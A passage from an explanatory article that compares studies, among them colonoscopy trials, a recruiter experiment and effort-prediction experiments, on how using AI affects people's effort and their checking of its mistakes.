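People also misjudge the comparison that Lee's survey asked them to make. In Yu and colleagues' research, a separate group predicted that AI would lower their effort by 0.90 points, but the actual fall was 0.62. They were wrong mainly because they overestimated how hard the tasks would be without AI. Workers who compare a task they did with AI to an imagined version without it may also exaggerate how much effort it saved. However, professional work is much harder than these tasks, and people may know better what their own jobs involve.

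### How these sources compare with the experiments

| | Period studied | What was at stake | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter experiment | About an hour | A bonus of up to $20 | Time and clicks |
| Polish colonoscopies | About six months | Patients' health | None |
| Norwegian colonoscopies | Three and a half years | Patients' health | Time, for some patients |
| Default-judgment experiment | Four hours, including training | Little for the students | Time |
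| Survey of knowledge workers | Past tasks at work | Whatever their jobs involved | Self-report |
| Experiment on simple tasks | A few minutes per task | Very little | Time and self-report |

The hospital studies cover the longest periods and the highest stakes, but they measure effort worst. The Polish researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to distinguish less careful inspection from lost skill. Hospital records also contain only the growths that doctors found, so the number of adenomas the Polish doctors missed, and therefore their error-catching rate, is unknown. In the recruiter experiment, and in the experiments where nurses saw misleading predictions, researchers knew the right answers and could count people's mistakes.

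Longer use of AI could make people better or worse at checking its work. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, people told to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the following tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it, so reliance can grow within minutes. Over months, people may learn where the AI goes wrong and check it more efficiently, or they may lose knowledge they need for checking, as may have happened to the programmers who let AI write their code. The Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that months of use don't necessarily make experienced doctors worse, but each study covered one kind of task and a tool that only marks things for the doctor to inspect.

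High stakes don't guarantee careful checking either, as the court's missed defects show, but they make an undetected mistake harder to remedy.

None of these sources compares a better AI with a worse one, so they can't confirm or refute a reversal. Hospitals could make that comparison without taking AI away from anyone. A centre that already switches its software by date could alternate between an older version and a more accurate one, and record how long doctors spend inspecting the bowel with each.
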